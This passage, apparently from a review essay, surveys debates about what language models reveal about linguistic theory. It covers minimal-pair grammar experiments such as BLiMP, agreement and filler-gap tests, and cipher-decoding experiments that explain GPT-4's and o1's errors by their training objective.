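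Some generative linguists reject the idea that the models are irrelevant. Chesi (2025) argues in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* that the success of certain LLMs supports several ideas from the generative tradition. Chesi also thinks prominent colleagues attack the models without seriously considering the architecture and training that made them possible. Generative linguists distinguish an adult's grammar from the innate device that allowed the adult to acquire it. In these terms, a network's architecture is more like the innate device, because it gives the network some of its inductive biases.

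### Linguistic structure as a real pattern

Futrell and Mahowald try to keep linguistic theory without requiring it to match any particular part of a brain or a network. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". In Dennett's example, aliens can predict human behaviour perfectly using atomic physics but have no concept of belief or desire. They can calculate that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they miss the much shorter explanation that the person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. Dennett concludes that beliefs are real because they support simple predictions, including predictions about what would have happened in other circumstances.

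Some patterns are spurious. The philosopher McAllister notes that Dennett proposed two criteria for telling real patterns from spurious ones. A real pattern continues to hold in new cases (projectability), and describing things in terms of it takes less space (economy of description). Futrell and Mahowald take a simple example from Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 equals 5.8144144…, with 144 repeating forever, so anyone who has noticed the pattern can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without computing the digits before it.

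The argument about language is that a concept is real if it compresses and predicts behaviour, and that concepts such as "grammatical subject" do this for both people and language models. Subjects would then be real in both, even if many different and messy processes produce subject-verb agreement. Futrell and Mahowald compare linguistic theory with Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists kept when they learned about DNA.

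This is a reasonable defence of linguistic terms, but it does not show how a model produces its behaviour. Addition is a real pattern in Claude's sums, although Claude does not add by the method taught in schools. "Subject" may be a real pattern in GPT-2's choice of verbs in the same sense. Researchers could discover this from behaviour alone, which would give them a good description at Marr's computational level but not the algorithm. Futrell and Mahowald accept that more work remains after finding a pattern in behaviour. The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks they could claim more, because researchers can test whether a model implements a specific algorithm.

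In one of the 25 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2026 with Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask where the patterns are supposed to be. A pattern in the sentences people produce may not be a pattern in their minds, and Chomsky's followers care about minds. But in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that LLMs are good scientific models of certain aspects of human language.

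They also suspect that the comparison with Dennett is backwards. One of Dennett's examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple, discrete rules. For instance, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours. These rules produce complicated shapes, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. By analogy, formal grammar might be the underlying reality, with the statistics of usage emerging from it.

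Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better analogy. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to each belief, yet beliefs still predict what people do. Their view seems closer to the truth for language models, at least at the lowest level, which engineers know is arithmetic on a very large number of weights. But the philosophical argument does not rule out a discrete grammar at some level between the weights and the output.

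### Which linguistic theory the models support

Futrell and Mahowald also argue that the success of language models strengthens the case for usage-based theories. These theories treat categories and meanings as matters of degree, and until recently nobody could turn them into a system that produced fluent sentences. Language models show how this can work. Inside a model, the vector for "fire" is a little different in every context, and the vectors for campfires form a separate cluster from those for burning buildings. Similarly, "green tea" can be partly a stored expression and partly a combination of "green" and "tea".

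In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) replies that networks can implement generative theories too. McCoy and colleagues had tested this in 2020 with Optimality Theory, a generative theory in which a grammar ranks constraints that may conflict. They used the theory's account of syllables to define a space of possible languages, then trained a network on many languages from that space. The network learned which kinds of language were likely, which gave it something like a universal grammar for syllables. It could learn a new language's syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it had been trained on.

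The network could still learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data. McCoy argues that the network can be read either as a mixture of generative and usage-based ideas, or as discrete at Marr's computational level and graded at the algorithmic level. McCoy also suggests that ordinary language models may have acquired some formal structure from their architecture or from training on computer code.

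Futrell and Mahowald agree that models could turn out to use generative machinery, which they say would be a striking victory for the generative tradition. But they think the success of models so far favours its rivals. A connectionist or distributional semanticist from the 1980s, unlike a generative linguist, could look at today's models and say "I knew it could work".

That is a fair point about who better predicted how to build a language system, but it is much weaker evidence about what that system does. McCoy's experiment shows that a network can have generative biases when researchers deliberately train them in, but it does not show whether commercial LLMs have any. It also weakens a natural argument for usage-based theories. If a network trained to follow a discrete theory behaves in a graded way, graded behaviour in an LLM cannot show that no discrete theory applies.

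### The aliens who read everything

In another of the commentaries, the computational linguist Philip Resnik doubts that shared behaviour implies shared mechanisms. He imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth after billions of years of separate evolution. Within a year they have absorbed nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and they let scientists examine their "brain-boxes". Resnik asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in those boxes to correspond to the ones in human heads.

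Resnik criticizes the contravariance principle, the idea that very different systems tend to solve hard problems in the same way. He points out that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also argues that language is a set of quite distinct subproblems rather than one hard problem, so the constraints on each may be too weak to force a single solution. He thinks LLMs are useful tools for psycholinguists, for example for estimating how predictable a word is, but poor candidates for models of the mind at any of Marr's three levels.

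Futrell and Mahowald dispute the claim about subproblems, citing evidence that people process sound, grammar and meaning together more than psycholinguists once assumed. They also extend the animal example by imagining that sharks with easily examined brains landed in front of dolphin scientists. They argue that the scientists would learn a great deal about catching prey, even though sharks use a different mechanism, and would find out which of their assumptions were true only of dolphins.

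Resnik seems to have the stronger argument about convergence. Dolphins would learn something from sharks, but that does not show that the two are likely to share a mechanism. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence in theory does not guarantee it in practice.

The thought experiment is less discouraging for anyone who wants to understand the aliens themselves. The aliens learned human languages from human writing, so a scientist who opened one of the boxes would reasonably start by looking for nouns, verbs and subjects. It would be a mistake to assume that these categories must be there, or to look for nothing else.

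In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) raise a related problem with using probabilities as explanations. Psycholinguists often predict how hard a word is to process from its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it. Nair and Phillips see this as a return to the 1960s, when researchers tried to predict the difficulty of a sentence from the number of grammatical transformations in it. That theory failed in many cases, although some of its findings survive.

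Surprisal is more accurate on average, but it doesn't distinguish between words that are probable because the sentence calls for them and words that are probable merely because they are associated with other words nearby. It also poorly captures how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom. Nair and Phillips conclude that probabilities may describe which words are predictable without describing how people process them.

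Futrell and Mahowald accept that researchers must say which level they are trying to explain, and think evidence of deeper parallels is accumulating. The objection also applies to the study of models, because even a complete list of the probabilities a model assigns would not show how it computes them.

### Structuralism without the mind

Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) starts from a different tradition, that of the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a sign gets its value from its relations to other signs. For example, English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, while French uses "mouton" for both. "Mouton" and "sheep" therefore have different values, even when they refer to the same animal.

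Weatherby argues, roughly, that signs have meaning through their relations to one another, and that a language model learns these relations from text and produces meaningful language. Weatherby concludes that language can operate as a system of signs with no thinking mind behind it, and that we therefore need a theory of signs. On this view, generative AI produces culture and does not simulate cognition, and researchers who ask whether models think like people have chosen the wrong frame.

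This view has some historical support. Futrell and Mahowald describe how structuralist linguists before Chomsky looked for "discovery procedures", formal methods for finding linguistic structure in a body of text. In 1955 Zellig Harris proposed finding the boundaries between meaningful parts of words by, in effect, calculating how predictable each element is from the ones before it. Engineers now use a closely related method to cut text into tokens. Chomsky argued that such procedures were a distraction, and most American linguistics departments came to agree with him. Structuralism therefore has a better claim than generative grammar to have anticipated language models.

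One objection is that human language also depends on reference. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point out that children learn words for concrete objects early, because they can see what those words refer to, and learn function words such as "the" later, even though these are more common. This is compatible with Weatherby's claim, which is that language can work without such contact with the world, not that children learn it that way. The claim fits a model trained only on text better than it fits current systems, which also learn from images and feedback on their answers.

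A more serious difficulty is that structuralism could describe the system of relations between words in a model without explaining how the model uses it. Two models could contain the same contrasts between "sheep", "mutton" and every other word, and still choose between "is" and "are" by different steps. Weatherby may be right that we can study a model's language without attributing thought to it. But cognitive scientists' methods for inferring hidden procedures from errors also work whether or not the system has a mind.

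### What to look for inside a model

The disagreements become easier to test when they lead to different expectations about what researchers will find in a network.

Someone who thinks models have replaced linguistic theory should expect linguistic categories to be of little use for explaining what happens inside them. They would search for structure without deciding in advance what it should be, or try to predict behaviour from the training data. Evidence against this position would be a short linguistic rule that correctly predicted the effects of altering a model's activations. For example, researchers might change the activations that seem to encode "plural subject" and find that the verb changes as predicted across many kinds of new sentence.

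The claim that models only track surface statistics implies that researchers should find shortcuts, such as stored word sequences or a tendency to make verbs agree with the nearest noun. Evidence that a model builds and uses hierarchical structure, including in sentences unlike those it trained on, would refute that claim. No experiment on a model's internals alone could refute the separate claim that children learn language differently from models, so interpretability researchers can leave that question to people who study children.

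The real-patterns view is compatible with a wide range of mechanisms, which makes it harder to test. A researcher who holds it should look for something that plays the role of a subject, even if it is graded and spread over many parts of the network. It would count against the view if the model used unrelated mechanisms for different verbs and constructions, so that any accurate description had to list them one by one and the concept of a subject did not simplify it. The generative and usage-based versions are easier to tell apart. A generative linguist would expect one mechanism to handle all the constructions that their theory treats alike, such as questions and relative clauses. A usage-based linguist would expect the mechanisms to depend more on particular words and how often people use them.

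A structuralist should compare whole systems of relations, for instance by checking whether words that contrast in similar ways have similar arrangements of vectors in different models. Finding such arrangements would only weakly support structuralism, because training on text makes some of them almost inevitable. Researchers would learn more by finding that a model's use of a word depended on something other than the word's relations to other signs, such as what the model had learned from photographs of sheep. Structuralists could reply that photographs are signs too, but they would then need to say what could count as evidence against their theory.

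## Grammar experiments on model behaviour

Psycholinguists often write two versions of a sentence that differ in one respect and measure how long people take to read each. Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model, using the probability it gives to a word in place of the reading time. They don't need to see the model's weights or know how it works, so these experiments provided some of the first evidence that neural networks had learned any grammar.

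### Why a sentence's probability is not enough

Checking whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones is a poor test of its grammar. GPT-2 gives a higher probability to "Snails died the old" than to "The ancient crustaceans expired", but an ideal model of English would too, because people rarely write about crustaceans expiring.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, make this precise. They imagine that a writer chooses a message *m* and then puts it into words, either correctly (*g* = 1) or with a mistake (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then

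P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*), summed over all messages *m* and both values of *g*.

A string can be improbable because it contains a grammatical mistake or because few people want to say it. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because most writers refer to only one moon.

Two sentences form a minimal pair if they express the same message and only one has a mistake in it. P(*m*) is the same for both, so the difference in their probabilities is mostly the effect of the mistake. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. Hu and colleagues then pooled the sentences and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by probability alone. Even after corrections for length and word frequency, a randomly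 chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Evelina Leivada and other critics regard this overlap as a sign that models lack grammar, since people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. Hu and colleagues reply that some overlap is unavoidable because grammatical sentences have no maximum length. For any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are therefore less probable. This is a good reason not to expect a probability cut-off between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but it doesn't show that the model has a better way of telling them apart. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it does, since a small classifier using the model's activations judged single sentences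 better than a method based on probability.

### Minimal pairs and the 2 × 2 design

The simplest minimal-pair test gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares log P(are) with log P(is). Both words follow the same context, so the sentence's topic and length can't affect the result. Researchers often report a word's surprisal instead, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits and rises by one bit each time the probability halves. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals. For GPT-2, it is about 49 bits for the sentence about snails and 55 for the one about crustaceans.

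One difference between "are" and "is" has nothing to do with agreement, which is that one of them may be more common. A model that simply favoured "are" everywhere would pass every test with a plural subject. Researchers deal with this by crossing two subjects with two verbs. Here are some invented probabilities:

| Context | P(is) | P(are) |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.16 | 0.01 |
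| The keys to the cabinet | 0.08 | 0.04 |

This imaginary model gets "keys" wrong, because it still gives "is" the higher probability. But changing "key" to "keys" has made "are" four times as probable and "is" half as probable. The measure that captures this is

[log<sub>2</sub> P(are | keys) − log<sub>2</sub> P(is | keys)] − [log<sub>2</sub> P(are | key) − log<sub>2</sub> P(is | key)],

which here is −1 − (−4) = 3 bits. If "is" is more probable than "are" by some constant factor in every context, the factor appears in both brackets and cancels. The measure also catches a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun. That noun is "cabinet" in all four cases, so such a model would score zero.

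GPT-2 chose the right verb after a singular subject in only 79% of cases. Futrell and Mahowald also compare the probability of the same verb after singular and plural subjects. "Is" was more probable after the singular subject in every case, and "are" was more probable after the plural in 95%. So GPT-2 didn't ignore the subject even when it chose the wrong verb after a singular one. The singular subject still raised the probability of "is", but not enough to exceed that of "are".

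### Agreement results since 2016

In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues published the best-known early study, on recurrent networks, the design that preceded the transformer. Futrell and Mahowald write that such networks had the rudiments of agreement by then. Later researchers tested models on nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", followed by "sleep" or "sleeps", so that the models couldn't rely on familiar combinations of words. According to Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, models did well on these too, in several languages. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) goes further, replacing the subject with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs" and putting nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb. It concludes that the models' generalizations go beyond which words tend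 to appear together.

The standard collection of minimal pairs is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. Its 67 sets of pairs cover agreement and many other parts of English grammar. Most of its words are common, so a model might do well through familiarity with the vocabulary. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt all 67 sets with words of controlled frequency. In the hardest version, a typical noun, verb or adjective occurs about once in 14 million words. For example, the model has to choose between "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

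Seven open models, none of them trained to follow instructions, scored between 76% and 79% with common words and only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower with the rarest ones. Agreement and other contrasts in word form held up best. The losses were mostly in contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive. Memory for familiar word sequences would not explain why the models did almost as well with rare words. The losses on word-specific contrasts are only weak support for usage-based linguistics, because generative linguists also expect people to learn verb by verb which ones have a passive.

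Scores in the seventies look low for 2026, and BLiMP itself may be part of the reason. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined 348 BLiMP pairs, each judged by about 20 people. In 19 of the pairs, no more than half the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP counts as correct. One of these pairs was "James is pleasant to flee from", which BLiMP counts as correct, and "James is apt to flee from".

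Tang and Qu also had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna choose the more natural sentence in each pair. The models matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, compared with 87% for a single human judge. But on the pairs whose BLiMP labels English speakers reject, the models chose against the label only 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a single judge. BLiMP has been public for six years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data.

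Models from different companies seem to share weaknesses that people don't have. Tang and Qu took the English and Quebec French sentence pairs where people agreed with the labels and had Gemini rate each sentence separately. Ten smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs where Gemini didn't rate the correct sentence higher than on the rest.

In other cases models and people make the same mistakes. People are more likely to overlook the error in "The key to the cabinets are" than in "The key to the cabinet are", an effect called agreement attraction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that a plural noun in that position lowers the surprisal of the wrong plural verb by 2.4 bits, which makes the verb about five times as probable. In the experiment on phrases like "to the cabinets", the effect was pronounced only in ungrammatical sentences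 with a singular subject, as it is in people.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that such errors may mean that models use specific patterns or surface heuristics, not a general rule of agreement. That is possible, but the errors are not strong evidence for it, because the models struggle with structures that people also find hard, and most linguists would say that people know the rule.

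### The test for filler-gap dependencies

In "I know what the guest broke at the party", the word "what" is understood as the object of "broke", although the object's usual place after the verb is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. A sentence with only one of the two is ungrammatical: "I know what the guest broke the vase at the party" has a filler but no gap, and "I know that the guest broke at the party" has a gap but no filler.

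Ethan Wilcox and colleagues began testing models on such sentences in 2018. A typical test crosses the presence of a filler with the presence of a gap and measures surprisal at the point where the sentences diverge. These figures, for the word right after "broke", are again invented:

| Beginning of the sentence | "the" (an object follows) | "at" (a gap) |
|---|---|---|
| I know that the guest broke … | 2 bits | 9 bits |
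| I know what the guest broke … | 6 bits | 3 bits |

With "what" at the start, an object becomes 4 bits more surprising and a gap becomes 6 bits less surprising. The total effect is

(6 − 2) − (3 − 9) = 10 bits.

A model would score zero if it retained no information about the filler by the time it reached "broke". It would also score zero if the only effect of "what" were to make everything afterwards harder to predict, because this would add the same amount to both figures in the bottom row.

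Researchers can then make the test harder by putting more words between the filler and the gap, which defeats any model that relies on short sequences. They can also test islands, the places where English forbids a link between filler and gap. For example, "I know what the guest who broke left early" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside the relative clause "who broke". A model that has learned this restriction should not expect a gap there, so the 10 bits should shrink towards zero.

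Futrell and Mahowald count filler-gap dependencies among the structures that models have learned, though they note that later studies challenged and refined the first results. The hardest case to explain by memorization is a rare construction. English allows "Surprising though it may be", and also "Surprising though I know it may be", in which the displaced word crosses a clause boundary. Mahowald and colleagues cite a search of 7 billion sentences that found only 58 examples of the longer kind, yet models show some sensitivity to it. Experiments on a model's internals are needed to show how it connects a filler to its gap.

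### Asking models for grammaticality judgements

Linguists usually get their data by asking people whether a sentence is acceptable, and some researchers have asked models the same question. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT about each of 80 English sentences ten times. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical. The models were right 57% of the time. They answered yes to 75% of the questions, did no better than chance on ungrammatical sentences, and often changed their answers when asked again. A group of 80 people did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and were more consistent.

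Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models lacked a human-like knowledge of grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already argued against conclusions of this kind. To answer whether a sentence is grammatical, a model must have learned what "grammatical" means as well as the grammar itself. Futrell and Mahowald add that even a set of formal grammar rules that described English perfectly couldn't answer the question.

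In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) then reused the 80 sentences, pairing each with a new one and comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models were at or near 100% on every construction except sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where people also scored below chance. In the original study, people had to choose between two keys, while the models could answer freely. Given the same wording and the same two options, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than the people. Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the labels. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" was labelled ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it.

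Dentella and colleagues reasonably argue that if fluent text is evidence that a model knows grammar, behaviour unlike that of people should be evidence against it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that critics also object to comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, since nobody can measure the probabilities in a person's head. Still, a wrong answer to a question about grammar can come from failing to understand the question. In a clear recent case from White and Arase, asking the question alone would have missed most of what Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, could do. It scored 78% on pairs with common words when they compared probabilities, but 56%, close to chance, when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable.

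In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One question was based on "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical if "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow" (dogs that are followed by dogs follow dogs). They replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", which could mean either a group of alien creatures or "to please". They then added one word too many and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". The model answered that it was grammatical.

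Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, object that they weren't sure of the answer themselves. The prompt doesn't specify whether the verb takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They tried the question on 2026 versions of ChatGPT and Claude and thought both did very well. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted, and noted that the analysis would change if "glart" arranged its subject and object differently from "please". However, they quote a string of five words, not the six in the published prompt, so Claude may have been asked a different question. They also say they don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts.

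Murphy and colleagues' other results are hard to interpret for similar reasons. When they gave o3-mini-high a list of 16 sentences, it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also rejected three of the five grammatical ones. The older models had the opposite bias, towards answering yes. One of the three was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which Murphy and colleagues count as grammatical because Saul could be a prize. Many people might also reject that sentence. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores to compare with the model's.

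Prompting models for grammar judgments works better than it used to. Tang and Qu found 94% to 95% agreement, although this fell to between 81% and 90% when the models rated sentences one at a time. According to Pohl's report for UC Berkeley, Gašper Beguš and colleagues gave 120 complex sentences to several versions of ChatGPT and to Llama 3.1 and asked for analyses and diagrams. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models can "reflect on how language is organized". Prompting is sometimes the only method available, because companies often don't let outsiders see a model's probabilities.

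Even a correct answer to a question about grammar may not show how a model writes. Models are trained on linguistics textbooks, and Futrell and Mahowald point out that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about grammar from the one it uses to write. Similarly, Claude described adding by carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one Claude uses. Researchers studying what produces "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should therefore give more weight to the probability the model assigns to "are" than to its explanation.

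### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence, which helps to sort out these tests. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of a language right, including its grammar and word formation. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. This differs from Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Asking a model to judge a sentence tests some of both formal and functional competence, which is one reason the results are hard to interpret.

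The distinction comes from the study of the brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a computer program. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that a system good at language must be good at thinking, or that one bad at thinking must be bad at language.

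"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" concluded that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy. The conclusion about formal competence has held up, but much of the evidence about functional competence is now out of date. It included GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition and GPT-4's trouble with larger numbers, whereas current models can do research mathematics. Other examples came from models of the same period, such as the output "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." New tests would be needed to show whether current models make the same mistakes.

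The distinction between form and use may still hold even if its original examples don't. Mahowald and colleagues argued that predicting the next word was enough for a model to master the form of language but not its use, and that developers were already turning to more specialised training and external tools. Companies have since trained models extensively on problems with checkable answers, so the later gains in reasoning are to be expected on this view. The gains don't confirm the further suggestion that a model would need separate machinery for the two kinds of competence, because two abilities can improve at different times and still use the same parts of a network.

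### From sensitivity to mechanism

A well-designed experiment can show that a model is sensitive to a structure, meaning that its probabilities change when the structure changes and everything else stays the same. It can also rule out particular explanations. A rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong verb after "The keys to the cabinet", and stored pairs of nouns and verbs can't supply the verb for an invented noun such as "wug".

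A model that matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence would pass every test of the form "The keys to the cabinet". To rule this out, researchers need sentences such as "Near the cabinets the key is", where the first noun isn't the subject. A model could pass those too by matching the verb to the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition. Each new set of sentences eliminates some rules, but someone can usually think of another rule that fits all the results so far. The remaining rules become more like the linguist's own, which is a reason to take the linguist's account seriously as a description of what the model computes.

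A rule that fitted a model's behaviour on every sentence still wouldn't show how the network carries it out, and examining the network's activations doesn't necessarily show this either. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found a boundary in models' activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but what puts a sentence on one side or the other is still unknown.

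## Psychology experiments on model behaviour

In a grammar experiment, the researcher usually knows the rule and tests whether a model's behaviour fits it. Cognitive psychologists often have no such rule, so they infer a hidden procedure from what people get wrong, which things people find similar and what makes a task harder. Researchers now use the same methods on language models, a practice some of them call machine psychology.

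Ku and colleagues group the methods by Marr's levels of analysis. At the computational level, researchers ask what problem a model had to solve in training, or compare its answers with the rules of logic or probability. At the algorithmic level, they study errors, similarity judgements and word associations. At the implementation level, they borrow methods from neuroscience.

A psychological theory is more useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody had noticed. Reporting that a chatbot showed a "bias" on a psychological test may only give its behaviour a new name. The experiments that Ku and colleagues describe vary a good deal in how far they go beyond this.

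### Predicting errors from the training objective

Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, related birds that depend less on stored seeds. Biologists can explain this difference by the problem each species had to solve. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to LLMs in *Embers of Autoregression*. "Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.

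One of their tasks was to decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. A model trained on text should choose the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) · P(output) / P(input).

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it can't affect the choice. The model should therefore choose the output with the highest value of

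P(input | output) · P(output).

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate output fits the coded message. The second, the prior, is the probability of the candidate as a piece of text, whatever the message. Only one output fits a rot-13 message, so its likelihood should be 1, every other candidate's should be 0, and the prior should make no difference. But a network that has learned from examples rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. If a wrong candidate has even a small likelihood, a high prior can make it the most probable output.

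One coded message stood for "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose a model gives this sentence a likelihood of 0.9, and gives the same sentence with "own" a likelihood of 0.01. Suppose also that the version with "own" is 1,000 times more probable as English. (These figures are invented.) The model then prefers "own" to "owl" by

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.9 × 1) ≈ 11 to 1,

even though it reads the cipher almost perfectly. GPT-4 did answer "own".

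McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this argument. Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, because less training on a task makes the likelihoods less accurate. Finally, they should sometimes do better when the input is probable text, though this effect should be weaker. The argument is only that a system trained on this problem should behave roughly as if it calculated a likelihood and a prior, whether or not it does.

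### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy, Yao and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, then added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 for the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2024). For the ciphers, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words to make the sentences less probable, then shuffled the words to produce strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The obvious procedure for decoding a cipher or reversing a list of words works equally well whether or not the text makes sense. However, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the news sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of the words in a list, it scored 97% if the answer was a news sentence and 53% if it was a shuffled one.

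GPT-4 scored far higher when counting 30 letters than when counting 29, which fits the same prediction. In a test with lists of up to 100 words, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in web text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). Accuracy also correlated more strongly with frequency for every other model except Llama 3.

The frequency of a task had an even more striking effect. Some cipher shifts are more common than others. Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and a shift of one is the natural example for a tutorial. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. The number of steps in the task would not predict this difference. GPT-4 also sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% of the time in reverse. McCoy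 and colleagues found almost no difference between ascending and descending order for numbers (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of ten, and for one of them it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When the likelihoods carry almost no information, the answer depends on the prior, and famous quotations have high priors. GPT-4 also decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time". The prior for English text can't explain this error, because "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". Words about ciphers in the instructions probably influenced the answer.

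These results support explaining the models' behaviour by their training objective, because the researchers found the errors by reasoning from that objective and would otherwise have had little reason to look for them. Someone testing a decoder would not normally check whether its performance depends on how plausible the message is. The objective is also causally linked to the behaviour. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that during pre-training only the probability of words given the preceding words drives changes to the weights. If the most probable continuation were false or incoherent, the training procedure would not detect this.

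However, the explanation is less specific than the title suggests. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of its output. The experiments show that training on text affected these models' behaviour, but not that next-token prediction in particular was responsible.

### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers then tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better than earlier models on most tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

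Task frequency had much less effect on o1's accuracy than on GPT-4's. For example, GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1 used far more tokens on the second-letter version. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was less accurate at sorting them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

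A standard transformer has no equivalent of reaction time for a single token, but researchers can use the number of tokens a model writes before answering as a rough substitute. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that most models wrote longer reasoning on questions where people's answers varied more, but the length of that reasoning was less closely related to how long people took to respond.

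Errors can also suggest which procedure a model uses. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Working one letter at a time, it averaged 32% accuracy, although it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as one would expect if each step carried some risk of error, but it rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. A person can undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward instead of 25 back, and GPT-4's errors suggest that it used the shorter route. Accuracy also spiked at 13, which needs the most steps even by the shorter route but is the most common shift online. Changing the probability of the answer moved accuracy from 26% to 70%. Prabhakar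 and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined memory with error-prone step-by-step reasoning. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

More recent evidence is limited. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on a set of decryption problems and found that they often got names wrong under some ciphers. Names are hard to guess, so this fits the prediction, but the errors could have other causes. McCoy and colleagues did not test o1 on counting, so the scores for 29 and 30 letters should be treated as results for older models only.

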